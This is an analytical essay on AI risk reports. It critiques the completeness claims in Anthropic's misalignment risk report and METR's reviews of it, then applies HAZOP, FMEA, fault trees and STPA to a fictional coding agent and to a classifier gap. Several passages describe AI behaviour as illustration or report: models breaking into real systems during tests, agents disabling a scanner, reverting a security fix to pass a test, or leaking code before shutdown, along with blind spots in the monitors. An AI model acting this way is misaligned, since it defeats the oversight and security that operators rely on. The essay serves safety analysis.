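All eight pathways are serious possibilities, but their names are very general. A model that slants a summary for a defence minister and one that quietly changes the figures in a pandemic plan would both come under the eighth. Someone who has thought carefully about the first case could easily have no safeguard against the second. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the list takes up less than a page, and the assessments of the individual pathways take up about two more. This makes it hard for a reader to tell which specific sequences of events Anthropic's staff considered, though it doesn't mean they spent little effort on the pathways, since most of the supporting evidence is in other parts of the analysis, such as the description of monitoring.

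The list is also mostly about AI companies. If an electricity company used a misaligned agent to balance its grid, and the agent deliberately caused a long blackout across several countries, none of the eight pathways would describe it. Anthropic may have good reasons to think that its models couldn't do this or that the harm wouldn't be large enough, but the argument about the eight pathways doesn't include them.

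### Dividing up the expected harm

The risk in the August argument is defined as the total catastrophic harm expected, despite safeguards, from misaligned computations in the models covered. The two models that matter most are Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model known only as Model 2. A computation counts as misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model.

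Anthropic then asks two things about the harm. Did the misalignment emerge naturally in training, or did a person or another AI put it there on purpose? And does the harm come about through one of the eight pathways? These questions divide the expected harm into three parts:

*total harm = covered harm + uncovered harm + engineered harm*

Harm from natural misalignment is covered if it comes through a listed pathway and uncovered otherwise. Harm from misalignment that someone introduced deliberately is engineered, whatever the pathway.

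This is a partition, so it includes everything within the definition of the total. But the uncovered part is a version of "everything else", and Anthropic still has to show that it has dealt with its contents.

Anthropic further divides covered harm by whether it has reason to believe that a form of misalignment exists and whether that misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations or only in narrow ones. For each kind, the expected harm is the probability of the misalignment, multiplied by the harm it would cause, multiplied by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

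| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in narrow situations | Rated jointly with harm, as low | Rated jointly with chance, as low | Low |

Multiplying the factors makes the argument less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic can admit that known misalignment is common and still conclude that the product is small. If a reviewer rejects one factor, the others may keep the estimate down. Anthropic does not split its estimate of uncovered harm into factors. That estimate depends on one claim, the seventh of eight in the argument, titled "Threat modeling is sufficient".

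The seventh claim matters more than it appears to because of how "severe" misalignment is defined. As thezvi summarises the definitions, misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. Anthropic's claims about unknown misalignment concern only the severe kind. If a model had a hidden tendency that could cause a disaster, but only through a pathway that nobody listed, the tendency wouldn't count as severe, so the claims that severe misalignment is unlikely wouldn't cover it. The company's audits might still detect it, but within the argument it would fall only under uncovered harm. thezvi also worries that the definitions encourage people to treat the chosen examples as the only threats that matter.

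The sum leaves out some harm. thezvi relays AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that a model could carelessly create a misaligned system, for instance when it launches a group of helper agents or trains a new model. The original mistake is not a misaligned computation under Anthropic's definition. The resulting harm might count as one if the new system is a covered model, but looking for misalignment in the first model would not have revealed the cause.

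Anthropic also claims that the risk of engineered harm is low, because it would be hard to insert a capable backdoor without detection and few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. The second reason is weaker than it sounds. As thezvi points out, someone could corrupt a model for a limited purpose and get a much worse result than they intended. For example, a criminal who only wants a model to ignore one kind of fraud could cause a catastrophe by accident.

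### The claim that the threat modelling is sufficient

Anthropic's argument for the seventh claim is roughly this:

1. The company has thought carefully about how misalignment in its current models could lead to catastrophe.
2. The eight pathways cover the possibilities that it could think of.
3. For each of the eight, there is a strong case that the harm is unlikely, or that the company would detect the problem and limit the damage in time.
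4. So natural misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through any other pathway.

The obvious objection is that this argument amounts to saying that the company tried hard. The first two premises describe the company's effort, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. The third is about the pathways on the list. None of the premises is about pathways missing from the list, which are the only subject of the conclusion.

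A long search by competent people is some evidence that a list of hazards is complete. If they spend months looking for ways a model could cause a catastrophe, they are likely to find the obvious ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such searches miss something major. A company could estimate this by comparing its old lists with what later went wrong, or by asking a separate team to draw up its own list and counting the important items that only one team found. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell whether a careful search finds nine in ten of the major pathways to catastrophe or half of them.

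The argument would also work if the unlisted pathways resembled the eight listed ones, because safeguards that stop all eight would then probably stop a ninth. thezvi objects that success against the eight would be good evidence of this only if they were a "held out test set". Machine learning researchers often keep back some data while building a model and test the model on it afterwards, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything general. Anthropic's staff knew the eight pathways when they designed their safeguards, so success against those pathways doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against one they hadn't anticipated.

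In a fairer test, one group would write down twenty pathways and show only ten to the people who build the safeguards. If the finished safeguards also stopped most of the hidden ten, this would be evidence that they work on pathways outside the list. Developers could then cite a test result instead of a judgement that unlisted pathways resemble listed ones, although the test would still provide little evidence about pathways that neither group could imagine.

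Anthropic's monitoring gives a partial reason to expect that its safeguards would also work against pathways it has not listed. Automated monitors check samples of its models' activity inside the company for anything that contributes to the eight listed pathways, and also for deception, deliberate sabotage of a task, weakened security and attempts to avoid oversight. A model following an unlisted pathway may well have to deceive someone, and the monitors could detect the deception without identifying the pathway.

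Choosing what to monitor also requires assumptions about where danger lies. According to thezvi, the monitors skip steps in which a model uses no tools, on the assumption that such steps can't be dangerous. But a model could persuade a tired engineer to postpone a security fix without using any tools. thezvi suggests having the monitors also flag anything they can't explain, and checking a random sample of everything. Both changes would help against hazards that nobody has listed, because neither requires describing the hazard in advance.

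Detection has also failed in practice. Anthropic's models reached the open internet during tests and broke into real systems, and Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review that it began after events at OpenAI. This happened in evaluations rather than ordinary internal use, so it doesn't refute the claims about internal monitoring. But it does count against the third premise, which depends on Anthropic noticing in time.

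Anthropic's report also gives the seventh claim little space for how much depends on it. The claim gets about two pages, while the claim that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely gets about twelve. The section on limitations has four headings, none of which is about a missing pathway. They cover the possibilities that models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, that their abilities may change suddenly with scale, that they may be better at recognising tests, and that narrow forms of misalignment may be worse than expected.

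Anthropic presumably thinks the uncovered harm is small compared with the covered harm, or at least not many times larger. But readers can't work out an upper limit from its published argument.

Anthropic deserves credit for writing the claim down. Most developers rely on the same premise without stating it, so critics have to identify it before they can challenge it. Anthropic gave the premise a number and listed reasons for it, so outsiders could say exactly where they thought the reasoning failed.

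### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". In April it rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models" in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Three days after publication, Anthropic amended the document to explain that some passages were about risks from alignment failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks". Without the correction, a reader could have thought those passages covered every future alignment failure.

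Anthropic's August 14 report lowered the company's confidence again, changing the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and the greater uncertainty they had created. It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and described the higher rating as a precaution. Press coverage also picked up other disclosures, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

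The arguments do not seem to support an overall rating of "very low". The total is the sum of covered, uncovered and engineered harm, none of which can be negative, so it must be at least as large as the largest of them. Anthropic rated covered harm "very low" but the other two "low". Unless "low" means less in those ratings than in the overall one, the total was already at least "low" before any allowance for caution. thezvi makes this point about engineered harm, and it applies equally to uncovered harm. As far as thezvi can tell, the scale has no strict definitions. On the same evidence, thezvi would lean towards "medium".

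The reason for the change also casts some doubt on the claim of sufficiency. Cyber risk is not one of the report's three main threat models, apparently because Anthropic doesn't consider it catastrophic enough on its own. Yet cybersecurity incidents led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk. This was a sensible response to new evidence, but it shows that a domain can be worth watching even if it falls below the cut-off for harm, because an incident there can reveal that a model doesn't behave as the analysis of the other domains assumed.

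### METR's reviews

Anthropic has had some of these reports reviewed by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. For its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used public evidence, its own measurements of the model and nonpublic material from Anthropic. Reviewers with this kind of access can compare a developer's list of hazards with what they know about the model from other sources.

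METR also reviewed the February report's section on automated research, then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make (METR, 2026). For each major claim, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning is rigorous, and whether METR agrees.

A reviewer who works through a developer's claims in this way will examine completeness only if the developer has claimed it. Otherwise, the reviewer can mark every claim as well supported without asking which hazards are missing from the list. Anthropic's August format has a practical advantage here because a reviewer can reject its seventh claim.

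METR's review of the August section on misalignment came out in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says that it changed none of its own conclusions during the publication process. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the result by saying that METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

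Those two judgements are compatible, because an outside expert may think a model is safe for their own reasons, such as experience with similar models, and still find the developer's argument unconvincing. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model might reasonably be reassured by the agreement about the rating. But that agreement is weak evidence for the completeness claim, because a reviewer can agree that the total risk is low without accepting the argument about uncovered pathways.

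Reading a report is also a limited way to find what it omits. Jurkovic and colleagues could think of a pathway that Anthropic had overlooked, but they lacked the access needed to find one in the company's logs. A METR staff member with closer access tried to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. Anthropic reported that none was as severe as those it already knew about. This suggests that its staff had found the worst weaknesses first, although one outsider could still add several items to a list drawn up by the people who knew the system best.

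## HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees applied to an AI system

Anthropic's eight pathways came from people thinking hard about what could go wrong. Engineers in chemicals, aviation and nuclear power do this too, but they also follow set procedures for deciding what to consider next. HAZOP (hazard and operability study), FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) and fault tree analysis are among the best known. A team that uses one of them can support its completeness claim with a record showing that it considered every item in a defined set. How strongly the record supports the claim depends on who defined the set and how.

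Take a coding agent at a software company. An employee types a request, and the agent installs the software packages it needs, edits files that the whole company shares, and reports what it did. It logs in with company credentials, so it can reach most of what an engineer can reach. The company will not accept the theft of customer records or the permanent loss of files it needs to operate. (The scores and probabilities in this example are fictional.)

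### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP in the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that the method assumes a problem can arise only when something deviates from the design intent. A HAZOP team therefore searches the system for possible deviations.

A HAZOP team first divides the system into nodes, each of which performs a function. The coding agent has four: taking the request, installing packages, editing shared files and reporting. The team then writes down the intent of each node. For editing, this might be "change only what the request requires, in the files it names, after the tests pass". Next, the team picks attributes that could vary, such as which files the agent edits, how much it changes and when. It combines each attribute with guide words, which are prompts such as "no", "more" and "other than". When a combination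 suggests a deviation that makes sense, the team looks for its causes and consequences and notes any existing safeguards.

Here is part of the worksheet for editing shared files:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent changes nothing but reports success | The edit fails and the agent doesn't check | Staff rely on a repair that doesn't exist |
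| More | It edits files that the request didn't name | It treats a vague request as a general clean-up | Colleagues lose their work |
| Part of | It updates a setting in one file but not in the files that depend on it | It doesn't find the other files | Former employees can still log in |
| As well as | It makes the change and also saves its credentials in the file | It wants them at hand for the next run | Anyone who can read the file can use them |
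| Other than | It follows an instruction planted in a file instead of the employee's request | It treats text it reads as a command | An attacker directs its edits |
| Reverse | It restores an older version | The older version passes a test that the newer one fails | A security fix disappears |
| Early | It edits before the tests finish | It mistakes a partial result for a pass | Broken code reaches everyone |

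Most engineers would think of the planted instruction without help, but fewer would think of an agent that removes a security fix to pass a test. The guide word "reverse" naturally suggests this second hazard.

If the team uses four attributes for each of its four nodes and applies all seven guide words to each attribute, it has 112 combinations and can show a reviewer its notes on every one. This is an advantage over an open discussion because the reviewer can point to a blank or careless entry. But the team can claim only that it considered 112 prompts. It thought of an attacker's instruction under "other than", but it may have missed another hazard that the same prompt covers, such as the agent editing a file that a second AI agent treats as its own instructions. And if nobody made the storage of credentials a node, none of the 112 prompts covers what happens to the credentials when the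 project ends.

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that a study's results may be questionable if its boundary is vague or too wide, or if it uses too many or too few guide words. Adapting the guide words to a new field also depends on the expertise of whoever starts the study, because there is no systematic way to do it.

Looking at one node at a time can also mislead the team. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a study of a driverless bus, points out that traditional HAZOP doesn't make clear how a risk in one module affects the modules downstream, or whether they would correct it. For example, the coding agent could slightly misread a request, which looks harmless at the first node, and as a result delete a folder two nodes later. The study adapts HAZOP to follow each deviation downstream.

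### FMEA

FMEA starts from a system's components. The coding agent's components include a language model, a package installer, a file editor, a credential store and a log. For each component, the team lists the ways it can fail, called failure modes, along with their causes and effects and any existing ways to detect them.

The team then gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10: severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. The product of the scores is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. One row of the worksheet might be:

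| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package installer | Installs a malicious package whose name is one letter away from the right one | An attacker's code runs with company credentials | 9 | 4 | 7 | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |

Teams use the risk priority number to decide what to fix. The hospital department in *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* treats anything below 125 as low risk and anything above 250 as high, and it always acts on high scores. The software company would have to act under that rule. If it adds a scanner that catches most malicious packages, the team might lower the detection score to 3, which would reduce the risk priority number to 108, in the low range.

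These numbers look more exact than they are. The hospital based its cut-offs on its own experience, and eleven staff members settled the scores by majority. Multiplying the scores is also a poor way to set priorities if the main worry is a rare catastrophe. A catastrophic failure that almost never happens and that nobody could detect scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, so it ranks below the malicious package even after the company has installed the scanner.

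A complete FMEA worksheet shows that the team scored every failure mode it listed for every component it listed. The scores can't reveal a component or failure mode that the team left out. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* that what the worksheet includes depends heavily on the experience of the experts who write it. They tested whether language models could suggest further failure modes for a radiotherapy planning system.

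### Fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from one bad outcome, called the top event. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

The team asks what could directly cause the top event, then what could cause each of those causes, and stops at basic events that it doesn't need to break down further. Logic gates connect the levels. An AND gate requires all the events below it, whereas an OR gate requires only one. For the coding agent, the tree might be:

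- **Top event:** an outsider obtains the agent's credentials, through either of these routes (OR)
  - a malicious package sends the credentials out, which requires both (AND)
    - **A:** the agent requests a malicious package
    - **B:** the scanner lets it through
  - an outsider reads the credentials in a shared file, which requires both (AND)
    - **C:** the agent saves the credentials in a shared file
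    - **D:** an outsider can open that file

In symbols, the top event is (A and B) or (C and D). A cut set is any set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. {A, B, C} is a cut set, but C is unnecessary. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines a cut set as minimal if no smaller set within it would also cause the top event. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {C, D}. Preventing any one event in a minimal cut set blocks that route to the top event, so the company could block both routes by preventing B and D.

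The team can also estimate probabilities. Suppose the yearly chances are 1 in 10 for A, 1 in 50 for B, 1 in 20 for C and 1 in 100 for D. If the events are independent, {A, B} has a chance of 1 in 500 and {C, D} a chance of 1 in 2,000. The chance of the top event is then about 1 in 400 per year.

The coverage claim here can be mathematical, since an analyst can prove that the tree has exactly two minimal cut sets. But the proof covers only the events that someone included in the tree. If a caller pretends to be from the IT department, the agent might send the credentials. This event alone would cause the top event, and it isn't in the tree. If it has a 1 in 100 chance per year, the true risk is about 1 in 80, five times the calculated figure. The tree also doesn't cover deleted files, which need a top event of their own.

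### Functions without a fixed intent

The coding agent was fairly easy to analyse because one company had given it one kind of work. A developer applying HAZOP to the underlying model would have trouble writing down the intent. "Write good code" leaves out most of what people use the model for. "Help with whatever the user asks, without causing harm" covers every use, but it makes every harm a deviation, so the team has to think of the harms with little help from the method.

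*ARGOS* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics. Automated hazard analyses usually start from a fixed list of a robot's functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and look up the risks of each. This stops working when people instruct robots in ordinary language, because a new instruction can create a function that wasn't on the list. An employee could likewise ask the coding agent to reorganise the company's backups, a task the HAZOP team never considered.

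The system boundary is also hard to define, because a developer can't name all the nodes of a system that its customers haven't built yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that customers fine-tune frontier models and build them into their own products, and that nobody has a standard way to list the resulting dependencies.

One solution is to analyse each application instead of the model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that systematic hazard analysis is well suited to products that use machine learning, and that existing work on anticipating harm focuses too much on the model and overlooks the safeguards around it. This seems right for the coding agent, whose owner can restrict it to a list of permitted tasks and analyse those. It helps less when a developer is deciding whether to release a model to millions of people, although the developer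 could still analyse its own internal agents this way.

### No catalogue of component failures

Engineers doing an FMEA on a pump know from decades of records that it can leak, seize or lose pressure. There is no comparable catalogue of failures for language models. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) compared the research literature on coding agents with incidents from real use. The three most frequent failure modes in the incidents were largely absent from the earlier literature, so an analyst who built an FMEA from that literature would have omitted them. Collecting incidents will improve the catalogue, but the next model may fail in different ways.

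An analyst also can't easily divide the model into smaller components. "The model produces a wrong answer" is a failure mode of the coding agent, but it is too broad to be informative, as "the aircraft crashes" would be for an aircraft. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume analysts can identify and specify failure modes in advance. Language models can also fail in ways that hide the error, which makes it hard to assign a detection score. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to borrow more from safety engineering, but they expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly on such systems.

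The fault tree also assumes that A and B are independent, since the estimate of 1 in 500 for the malicious package came from multiplying their chances. But if the scanner blocks a package, the agent might find a way to turn the scanner off in order to finish its task. If it did this every time, the chance would be 1 in 10. Engineers can include a common cause such as a flood in a fault tree, but an agent, unlike a flood, can look for ways around the safeguards.

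*Actual causality in fault trees* explains that standard fault trees also assume that once a system has failed, an additional failure cannot make it work again. AI systems can violate this assumption. An agent that is bad at following instructions may ignore the ones that an attacker has planted. If the developer fixes that weakness, the attack begins to work.

### Harm with nothing broken

Suppose an employee who is about to join a competitor asks the coding agent to collect all the customer contracts in one folder. The employee has permission to see them. The agent does the job quickly and accurately and logs it. The employee then copies the folder and leaves. No component has failed, and the agent has done what its designers intended.

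The HAZOP team could add "for honest purposes only" to the intent, which would turn this case into a deviation. But someone who adds those words has already thought of dishonest employees. The same problem arises when a criminal asks a model for malware and receives working code. In many of the worst misuse cases, the danger comes from the model working well, so a search for failures is poorly suited to finding them.

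Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others that tries to correct for this. It classifies an AI system's aspects under capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of life it can affect. Analysts then ask what harm could come from either competence or incompetence in each aspect. Asking what could happen if the coding agent were very good at finding documents might well lead them to the case of the departing employee. The coverage claim has the same form as in HAZOP. Analysts can show that they considered every aspect in the classification, but not that it includes every aspect that matters. STPA, which looks for unsafe control rather than broken parts, is another response to the problem.

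### Published uses on AI

Very few published analyses of frontier AI systems use HAZOP, FMEA or fault trees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls the application of established risk methods to frontier AI in general "comparatively limited". No frontier developer appears to have published a full worksheet or fault tree for one of its models, though some may have made them privately.

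More work exists on machine learning systems with a narrow job. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses HAZOP and fault trees together. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* extends HAZOP to the behaviour of learned components in an underwater vehicle. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* cites researchers who have adapted HAZOP to analyse the safety of AI-enabled systems. Designers can write down an underwater vehicle's mission, which avoids much of the trouble with general-purpose models.

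*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few uses of these methods on a language-model agent. The team, most of whom work at Reins AI, ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on synthetic documents and sorted the problems that their monitors reported by severity, using levels adapted from FMEA. The system sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 lesser ones to automatic tracking. This could save reviewers a lot of time, but it sorts problems after detection, and Boston and colleagues distinguish it from identifying risks at the design stage. It also can't assign a severity to problems that the monitors miss, and in this study the monitors could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because larger defects in the system hid the difference.

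The closest published match to the coding-agent example is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which analyses a coding agent at a frontier AI company but uses STPA and two related techniques instead. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists FMEA and HAZOP among strategies for people who build products on language models.

A search for "HAZOP" and "language model" mostly turns up research in which the model performs the analysis. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models produced were semantically valid. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) uses 126 fault trees to test whether models can reason about malfunctions, and *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews AI tools for writing FMEAs. This research may help hazard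 analysis take less effort, but it doesn't analyse the hazards of the models themselves.

An influential early review, Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), may partly explain the gap. It examined more than 100 risk assessment techniques and recommended ten to developers. It left out HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees as traditional hardware reliability techniques that might be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which involve complex interactions between events. Koessler and Schuett knew of earlier attempts to apply them to AI, including a 2015 HAZOP for computer vision, two adaptations of FMEA, and 2017 fault trees for a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Two of the ten recommended techniques are closely related to the fault tree. The fishbone diagram traces a risk back to its causes, and the bow tie diagram adds consequences and safeguards.

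Koessler and Schuett excluded some techniques but said that developers should reconsider them if hardware became more critical. One of their examples was using one AI system to keep another in check, which developers now do, as with Anthropic's automated monitors. A monitor also suits HAZOP much better than a general-purpose model does, because its intent can be stated in one sentence: flag dangerous activity in time for someone to stop it. The guide word "late" would prompt the team to ask how much damage a model could do before anyone reads the alert, and "part of" would prompt them to ask which activity the monitor doesn't cover. According to thezvi, Anthropic's monitors skip every step in which a model uses no tools.

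## STPA and its use on frontier AI

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) assumes that harm comes from inadequate control, even when no part of the system has failed. When the coding agent collected customer contracts for a departing employee, for example, every component worked, but nobody was responsible for checking what the employee did with them. An STPA team looks for gaps like this by asking who or what keeps the system safe, what commands they give, and how a command could be missing, wrong or late.

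Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). Mylius notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) that engineers in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry now use it widely.

In STPA, a controller is anything that gives commands, such as a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Its commands are called control actions, and the information it gets back is called feedback. Its process model is its picture of the thing it controls. Suppose a cook turns off the wrong burner and leaves the kitchen while a low flame still burns under a large pan. The knobs, valves and burners all work, but the cook's process model is wrong. The cook believes the flame is out, and the pan hides the feedback that would have corrected that belief.

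### Anthropic's classifier gap

Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, automatic filters that try to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's account of the company's August 2026 risk report, from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not protect the platforms on which contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the same figures and mechanism. The Next Web's account doesn't make clear whether the classifiers ran without effect or didn't run at all, but in either case they blocked nobody and no alert reached a reviewer.

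Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, reread every message people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

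The gap was a hazard that apparently never led to a loss. It is also a good case for STPA, because the classifiers could have worked perfectly wherever the company applied them.

### The four stages

An STPA team begins with the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here, the loss is mass death from a biological attack, and the hazard is that someone planning such an attack can get detailed help from the model. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard by its effect in the worst surrounding conditions, which here would include a contractor who has a laboratory and plans to kill people. This was plausible because outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes in its report that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026. The team then restates the hazard as a constraint that the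 system must satisfy, which is that nobody planning an attack can get this help.

The next stage is to draw the control structure, a diagram of what each controller commands and what feedback it gets. The version below is a simplified guess at the control structure around the contractor platforms.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards team | Decides which traffic the classifier must check | Alerts and logs |
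| Routing software | Applies the classifier to a piece of traffic | The labels on that traffic |
| Classifier | Blocks an answer | The text of the conversation |
| Vendor | Hires a contractor and grants access | Its own background checks |

In the third stage, the team takes each control action in turn and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA gives four ways to consider. For the routing software's command, "apply the classifier to this traffic", the answers might be:

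| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software doesn't apply the classifier to contractors, so one of them can get dangerous help |
| Given, and causes a hazard | The software applies the classifier to the company's own safety tests, which hides what the model would have answered and leaves a weakness undiscovered |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The classifier checks an answer after the contractor has read it |
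| Kept up for the wrong length of time | The classifier checks the start of a long conversation and stops before the dangerous part |

Each entry is an unsafe control action. At this stage, the team doesn't consider why the action would happen or whether a safeguard already exists. The actual gap belongs in the top row.

The fourth stage looks for loss scenarios, which are the causes behind each unsafe control action. The press accounts explain how the flag worked but not why contractor traffic carried it. An analyst might list these possibilities:

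- The safeguards team believed that the classifier covered everyone outside the company. That would be a flawed process model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report fits this explanation, because the company now says that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".
- The label "internal use" was ambiguous. Contractors do work for Anthropic on platforms the public can't reach, so an engineer could honestly have called their traffic internal.
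- The team relied on alerts to learn about problems, and the flag had stopped the alerts as well. A platform with no alerts would have looked the same as a platform with no misuse.
- Each organisation relied on the other. A vendor might screen its recruits lightly because it expects the AI company to filter what they see, while the AI company worries less about filters because the vendor has vetted the recruits.

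The company can then use these causes to identify safeguards. It could compare the number of exchanges on each platform with the number the classifier checked, which would reveal missing coverage whatever its cause. It could also regularly send, from every platform, a harmless test message that the classifier should block.

This analysis is easy to write once the gap is known. A real team would first have had to put the contractor platforms on the diagram, then pick out this command from many others. If the team had shared the view behind the February report, its diagram would have shown only customers, and it could have filled in all four rows carefully for customer traffic and still missed the gap. The example therefore illustrates how STPA works but is not evidence that STPA would have found the problem. It also does not show that STPA is better than HAZOP, whose guide word "no" leads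 to the same entry. The exercise is closer to CAST, a sister method that engineers use to investigate incidents that have already happened.

### Mylius's study

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company. The company doesn't know whether to trust the agent, which can access sensitive code and could leak it. Mylius took this scenario from a safety case sketch that Korbak and colleagues published in 2025, and wanted to find out whether STPA could add anything to such a case.

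The system in the study is the whole company, including its staff, monitoring software and file store, but not the public internet. The study covers only the period when the agent is in use, not the earlier design and testing of the safeguards. It identifies six losses, including fines, reputational damage and the loss of intellectual property, and 18 hazards that could lead to them, four of which appear in the paper. To keep the demonstration short, Mylius concentrates on one loss, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders.

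He then develops four unsafe control actions, with a loss scenario for each:

- The team in charge of safeguards shuts the agent down too late.
- A command to clear the agent's memory doesn't fully work.
- A human auditor approves work that should have failed the check.
- The agent uses its access to company files for something other than its task.

Mylius chose these four to show a range of causes and doesn't claim they matter more than the others. He sorts the causes into human, organisational, operational, technical and feedback factors.

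The late shutdown is the best example of an organisational cause. The team has detected an attempt to send code out of the company, and its rules require a shutdown. But the agent is in the middle of a high-priority project, so the team lets it finish under closer monitoring, and the code leaks. Mylius gives several causes. The company's business goals conflict with its security rules, and the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring is enough. Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown against the wishes of research managers, and decision-makers underestimate the damage a leak would do.

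The shutdown mechanism works, so a test of it would find no fault. If a safety case cited a successful shutdown drill as evidence that the company can stop the agent in time, a reviewer who knew of this loss scenario would ask whether anyone would give the order during a real incident. The company might respond by authorizing one named person in the security team to shut the agent down without anyone else's approval.

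This result is useful, but it is weaker evidence for STPA than it might seem. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding causes it omits was unlikely to be very hard. Goemans and colleagues also identified this particular cause by other means, acknowledging in their 2024 template that developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down. Mylius says that other systematic approaches might arrive at similar results.

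Mylius took the 18 hazards as given, assuming that the company already had a threat model listing them, and worked down from there. The study therefore shows that STPA can find a wider range of causes for hazards that somebody has already named. It doesn't show that STPA finds new top-level hazards, which are the omissions that would most damage a safety case. Mylius suggests that loss scenarios could lead analysts to new areas of risk, but the demonstration includes no example of this.

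The company in the study is also hypothetical. Mylius says that a real deployment would have more safeguards to include in the diagram, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. He also wants to see the method tried on other threat models, since one scenario is little evidence of how well it generalises. The study treats the model as a single controller, and he says that what happens inside it is a research area of its own.

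### Other uses on AI

Koessler and Schuett, among others, had argued for using STPA on AI before *From Silos to Systems*, by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, appeared in 2024. Mylius describes that paper as a set of case studies on narrow AI systems, showing how unsafe control actions can lead to loss scenarios. As with HAZOP, narrow systems are easier to analyse with STPA than general-purpose models are.

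Later studies of systems built around language models include the coding-agent study mentioned earlier, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). The latter applies STPA to tools that use a language model to help with safety analysis. The controllers in its analysis include the language model, the software that validates the model's output, a voting system, a gate that controls what the tool exports, and the engineer on call. Such a tool is worth analysing because engineers may never consider a hazard that it leaves out of an aircraft's safety analysis.

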